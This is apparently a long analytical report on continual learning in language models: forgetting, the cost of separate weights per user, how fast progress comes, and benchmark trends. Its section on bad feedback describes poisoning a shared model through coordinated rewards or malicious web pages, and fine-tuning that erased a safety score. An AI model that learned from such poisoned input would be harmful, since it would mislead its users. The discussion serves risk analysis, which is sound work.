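Self-written notes account for most of the improvement. The sleep method's lead over SEAL is modest, and the last column doesn't measure forgetting, because the model trained on all 200 passages in a single run. On a set of visual puzzles, the sleep method scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%, but with only eight test puzzles and five attempts at each, the difference is three attempts out of 40. The researchers had also left out puzzles that standard methods could not solve.

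SEAL's developers tested for forgetting and found that as the model learned passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. They had not trained it to retain earlier passages, and they suggest that it could write test questions for itself while it still has access to each passage. *STABLE* (2025) proposes a gate that measures how much each update would make the model forget, and rejects or shrinks the harmful ones.

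The sleep method is meant to avoid forgetting by adding capacity. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed. A fast block can pass its contents on and clear its spare weights, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass its contents, so a model of fixed size would eventually run out of spare weights. The experiments are too short to show how soon this would happen.

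### The cost of a separate model for each user

Even if a method worked, a company might not sell it. If a million users each had their own 16-gigabyte copy of an eight-billion-weight model, the copies would take up 16 petabytes, and running them would be a bigger problem than storing them. A chip has to read a model's weights to produce a token. If 100 users share the same weights, the chip can read them once to produce a token for each user, but if every user has different weights, it has to read 100 sets.

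The table below assumes that a chip can read 3.2 terabytes a second and that there are no other delays. The adapter adds two grids of weights, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, at four places in each of 32 layers, for a total of 16.8 million weights. The third row assumes that the model changes about 12% of its weights, the share that Tandon and colleagues updated in a model with 760 million weights.

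| What differs between users | Storage per user | Time to produce one token for each of 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 milliseconds |
| A small adapter | 34 megabytes | 6 milliseconds |
| 12% of the weights | 1.9 gigabytes | 62 milliseconds |
| All the weights | 16 gigabytes | 500 milliseconds |

The last row is also optimistic, since 100 full copies would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Adapters need much less memory because they can share one copy of the main model. Hope would need nearly as much memory as full copies, because almost all of its weights can change during a session.

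Long contexts have a similar problem, however. Each user's stored keys and values are private too, so the chip can't share them between users. For a model with 32 layers and eight heads of 128 numbers, a history of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than a full copy of the weights. Changed weights take the same space however long the history gets, so they could need less memory for someone who has used an assistant for months.

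### Bad feedback and outdated safety tests

A company could avoid most of these costs by applying everyone's updates to one shared model, but then any user could influence how it behaves for everyone else. An organised group could reward false answers until the model repeated them to other users. The group might not need many examples, since training on ten lowered Llama 2's score on a safety test from 100% to zero.

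Separate weights would confine the damage to one user, but honest mistakes would still cause trouble. If an accountant approves an answer that misstates a tax rule, the model becomes more likely to give that answer again, and each further approval strengthens that tendency. The accountant could delete a mistaken note, but to undo a change in the weights, the company might have to restore an older version of the model and lose everything it had learned since.

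Tandon and colleagues' model trains on whatever text it reads, without needing feedback. That text could include a malicious web page. The model also trains on its own output once it has written 1,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues suggest having the model filter or rephrase text before training on it.

Nathan Lambert, who thinks continual learning is unnecessary, also worries about what companies would do with it. Transformer quotes his warning that a fast, personal feedback loop to a company's AI could have dystopian results, as social media feeds that adapt to each user already have. He says he would welcome continual learning if companies had better incentives, but as things are, he would prefer that they not offer it to the public.

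Safety testing is also harder for these models. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, one of Tandon's co-authors, said at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". She also said that machine learning students are taught to treat mixing training with testing as "almost a sin".

A test covers one set of weights. A model that updated its weights every 1,000 tokens and handled 30,000 tokens a day would go through 30 versions daily. If a million users each had their own copy, that would make 30 million versions a day, far too many to test individually.

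Testers already face something similar with in-context learning, because a prompt can change how a model behaves even when its weights are fixed. They try many kinds of prompt, an approach that could also work for weight updates that disappear at the end of a session. It would work much less well for updates that build up over months, since nobody can try every history a user might give the model. A company could retest samples of its users' models and restore earlier versions of any that failed, but some models would misbehave before anyone tested them.

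### What companies offer instead

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported in early 2026 that no frontier model could learn by changing its weights during use. In the agent tests described earlier, some of which used models released later that year, the models also relied on context and notes while their weights stayed fixed. The public evidence suggests that nobody was selling a model that learned in its weights during use in 2026, and that Sholto Douglas's forecast for that year had not come true in this sense, although a laboratory could be using such a model privately. The essay also notes that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models.

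Developers do improve their models based on use, but in separate stages. They can collect users' reactions to a chatbot's answers, choose which to trust, train a new version, test it and release it with its weights frozen again. On a smaller scale, business customers can use Google's Vertex AI service to train an adapter for Gemini on their own examples. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic probably use similar techniques to reduce their training costs.

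More frequent retraining would narrow the gap but not close it. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that its developer updates every hour with news from the internet. At any moment, every user still gets the same model. This makes the model cheap to run and possible to test, but it learns nothing about one person's job unless the developer trains a version for that person.

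## Whether progress will come suddenly or gradually

Learning on the job could improve gradually if a developer retrained its model every month, then every day, then every hour. It could also improve suddenly if researchers found one missing piece, and a model that learns like an employee could then appear only months after models that could hardly learn at all. Poor early versions would give warning of gradual progress, but if progress were sudden, one year's disappointing results would be a poor basis for predicting the next year's.

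Whether progress is sudden or gradual may depend on whether we look at laboratory methods, the abilities of the systems people use, or the economy. A much better method could stay in the laboratory for years because a separate set of weights for each customer costs too much to run. A method could also improve slowly until it was just reliable enough to buy, and sales could then rise suddenly.

### How often technologies jump

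AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures a jump in progress by how many years ahead of the past trend it comes. Suppose the best score on a test of learning on the job has risen by two points a year and reached 10 in 2026. At that rate it would reach 40 in 2041, so if a system scores 40 in 2028, the discontinuity is 13 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) classifies a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years as moderate and a longer one as large.

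The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 contained a large one that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, came about 2,000 years earlier than the previous trend implied. Grace (2020), a summary by one of the researchers, counts ten events that caused large, clear discontinuities and five more that caused moderate ones.

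However, the group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit. Even in these trends, large, clear discontinuities occurred about once every thousand years on average, which is about a 1% chance per decade. Some of the trends go back thousands of years with poor data, so the rate for a modern technology could be higher.

What the trend measured also made a difference:

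| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 |
| A physical property, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Nuclear weapons increased the energy an explosive releases for its weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. Although the groups in the table are small, they give some reason to expect more jumps in narrow laboratory measures than in usefulness.

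Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest around the time of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

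### A missing link and pooled experience

The best argument for a sudden jump in ability is that most of the parts may already exist, with only a link from a model's context to its weights missing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that adding this link could bring a "step change in general capability", because models could build up skill over long tasks instead of repeatedly compressing their history into summaries. The LSTM is a precedent, since it too depended on one change to the design of a network's memory.

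The essay itself compares continual learning to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. It cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months before 2024 and every four to five months since. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the difference. If they are right, that breakthrough sped up progress without producing a large jump, and continual learning could do the same.

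A jump could be larger if copies of a model pooled their experience. If 10,000 copies each did a day's work and shared what they learned, they would gain 10,000 days of experience, or 40 years of work at 250 days a year. Patel argued in June 2025 that such a model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

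Copies would often learn the same things, though. If a problem comes up in one job in a hundred, 500 copies doing one job each have a 99% chance of meeting it at least once, so the other 9,500 add almost nothing. Rarer problems would justify more copies. Lessons about Patel's taste in video editing, however, wouldn't help much when editing for other people. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, added that pooling might produce slower gains if learning efficiently from each example takes a lot of computation.

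Someone would also have to combine the lessons without damaging the model. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to Patel that agents could work and periodically send what they learned to a central model, which would train on it in batches. That would resemble the staged retraining developers already do, but with better data, and the gains would arrive one batch at a time.

### Why Patel expects both a jump and a slow approach

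Patel seems to have changed his mind during 2025. In June, he wrote that solving continual learning would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". In December, he wrote that nobody would solve it in a single step and that he didn't expect runaway gains for whoever made the first breakthrough.

The essays conflict less than those statements suggest. In June, he already expected a "broken early version" to come first, with plenty of warning before anyone solved the whole problem. The jump he predicted was in economic value, once models could learn as people do. In December, he wrote mostly about how models would reach that point, and he still expected copies that merged their learning to become the main source of progress after human-level AI.

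His emphasis did change, and his expectations about value probably did too. In December, he predicted that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would still not have automated all knowledge work. If partial solutions earn that much, less of the value is left for a final jump. He also added that when one company releases a useful feature, rivals can often work out how it did it, and that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from users' chats, hadn't given any company a lasting lead.

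Patel compares continual learning to in-context learning. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but developers have spent the years since making inputs longer and improving how well models understand them. The comparison is apt because continual learning also has partial methods, each with drawbacks. Notes lose information, replay adds training, and private weights are expensive. Improving any one method would help but wouldn't remove the drawbacks of the others.

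Patel also predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. That would be a weak test of his view, since a company could use the name for better note-taking. Daniel Kokotajlo also expects progress in stages, though his date is much earlier. In his reply to Patel, he described the first version in his scenario as a "janky unprincipled solution" that better methods replace within months, so gradual progress can still be very fast.

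### How fast the economy could respond

Patel thinks companies would almost immediately adopt a model that learned like a person. They hire people all the time, even though it's hard to tell who will be good and new employees take months to train. A company could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself, and the copy could read all the company's internal messages in minutes. Patel thinks AI has had a limited economic effect because the models still lack the necessary abilities, and he calls it "cope" to blame slow adoption.

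Dario Amodei told Patel that adoption takes time even when a product works. Individual programmers and start-ups began using Claude Code many months before large firms, which had to get approval from lawyers and security staff and then plan how thousands of developers would use it. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but thinks the lag between extremely capable AI and trillions of dollars in revenue could be one or two years, or conceivably five.

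Amodei has better evidence about how companies buy software, but Patel has a point that programs that could learn a company's procedures on their own would need less adaptation. Both could be right if adoption sped up greatly as models got better at learning. Even then, the economy as a whole would probably change more gradually than any one customer, because an AI that is good enough for one job may be useless for another.

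### How smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps correctly to finish a task, and errors are independent. At 90% reliability per step, it finishes 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or 35%. At 99%, it finishes 90% of the time. For longer tasks, the change comes later and looks even steeper:

| Success per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
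| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the hundred-step task would see almost no progress while reliability rose from 80% to 90%, and then what looked like a sudden breakthrough. The effect is smaller in real work than in the table, because an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it.

Forgetting compounds over repeated updates. If each update to a model's weights makes the model permanently lose 1% of its remaining old facts, about 37% survive a hundred updates. If researchers cut the loss to 0.1%, about 90% survive. A model updated daily could thus go from losing most of its old knowledge within months to keeping most of it over the same period, even if the method improved only in small steps.

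Researchers have already disagreed about whether language models improve suddenly or gradually. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the apparent jumps came from the scoring. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, so steady improvement on each digit looked like no progress followed by a sudden jump. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

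In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. Some thresholds may therefore be real and not just a result of how the tasks are scored.

A sudden jump in scores can matter to customers even when it results from all-or-nothing scoring. A company that needs error-free accounts gets little benefit from accounts that are 90% right. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often closer to how useful a system is now, although partial credit better predicts when it will become useful.

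### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The most dramatic recent rise in scores came on a test of learning in unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the test, in which an agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The agent must discover the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions, and later levels build on what it could learn in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

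In March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7%. Both scores come from a minimal harness that lets the model carry notes from one turn to the next, and they seem comparable because ARC Prize described the harness similarly each time. With a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context, Astra scored 99.9%.

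The scoring accounts for some of the rise. For each completed level, the test divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the agent used, then squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took ten would get 1%. Later levels also count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first. The table below shows how an invented agent's score would rise if it completed one more level each time and wasted fewer actions:

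| Levels completed, out of five | Actions compared with a person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3 times as many | 2% |
| 3 | 2 times as many | 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 times as many | 30% |
| 5 | 1.2 times as many | 69% |

This resembles the real rise, but the real models improved somewhat differently. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep wasting actions even after it could finish the games. With OpenAI's context tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These results suggest a real threshold within each game, although the overall score can still rise gradually as a model understands more games.

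The harness also made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, which raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

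This is good evidence that connecting existing abilities can produce a sudden gain, since Sol's weights didn't change. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings. The score jumped because the test had left out an ability that users already had, so the products didn't improve by a comparable amount.

Results from other harnesses need more caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims a self-reported score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% without a harness. The foundation has shown that a harness's results can mislead when its designers have seen some of the games. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another game.

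The games also test only a small part of continual learning. An agent learns within one game, which a person can usually finish in minutes, and doesn't have to remember what it learned while learning hundreds of others. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In July 2026, before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience. So strong results on short games may not carry over to longer, more complicated ones.

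Scores also jumped on an earlier version of the test, which asked systems to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and this jump did involve changing weights. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% for five years. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that a system using test-time training reached 53.5% in 2024. Test-time training produced this sudden gain on one narrow test, but it did not give users a model that learned on the job.

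### A steady rise across many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by only six points a year.

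The arrival of reasoning models was a small jump by AI Impacts' measure. The record score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September, a gain that would have taken about 1.1 years at the earlier, slower rate. It took about a quarter of a year, so the discontinuity was less than one year of progress. The next record, in December, added another six points, but no later record through June 2026 added more than 3.2. The lasting change was that the rate of progress more than doubled.

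The index rose steadily even while scores on ARC-AGI-3 shot up:

| Model | Release | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the index rose by 6.6 points in five and a half months, almost exactly in line with its trend. Over the same period, the score on the games rose sixtyfold. Steady overall improvement may have brought models to the point where they could understand many of the games.

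A broad average can also hide a jump in one ability. If few of the tests depend on learning from experience, a breakthrough in continual learning would barely change the index. The estimates for single models are uncertain by about three points either way, which is enough to hide a small jump.

Progress on the index can be steady and still be fast. A discontinuity equal to ten years of progress at the current rate would be a sudden jump of 140 points, more than twice the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026. AI could change enormously within a few years without a jump that large.

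### What to watch for by late 2028

| | Evidence for a sudden change | Evidence for a gradual one |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods | A large model keeps its skills through hundreds of unplanned updates when earlier methods failed after about ten | Successive methods last for 20 updates, then 50, then 100 |
| Systems in use | One release multiplies how much agents gain from experience, with partial credit and the same harness | The gain rises by a few points with each release |
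| Economic effect | Firms hand over whole jobs within months, and the first developer's lead keeps growing | Rivals soon copy the feature, and firms use it for narrow tasks first |

Judging the second row requires data over time, and so far there is hardly any. Continual Learning Bench, which compares agents with and without their history, measured a best gain of 25% in 2026. If researchers ran the same test on each new model, they could tell whether a gain of, say, 60% in 2028 was a sudden jump or continued a steep trend.

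A separate experiment could test the argument about pooled learning. Researchers could have one version of a model learn from a month of work by a single copy, and another learn from a month of work by a thousand copies, then give both versions jobs that none of the copies had done. If the pooled version learned the new jobs much faster, that would considerably strengthen Patel's case for a jump in value. If it only knew more facts about the old jobs, pooling would look more like an efficient way to collect training data.

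The gradual view also predicts that companies will sell flawed versions of continual learning before good ones. If nobody has sold even a crude version by late 2028, that prediction will look less likely, but this won't show that a sudden advance is coming, because it could be explained equally well by nobody yet knowing how to solve the problem.
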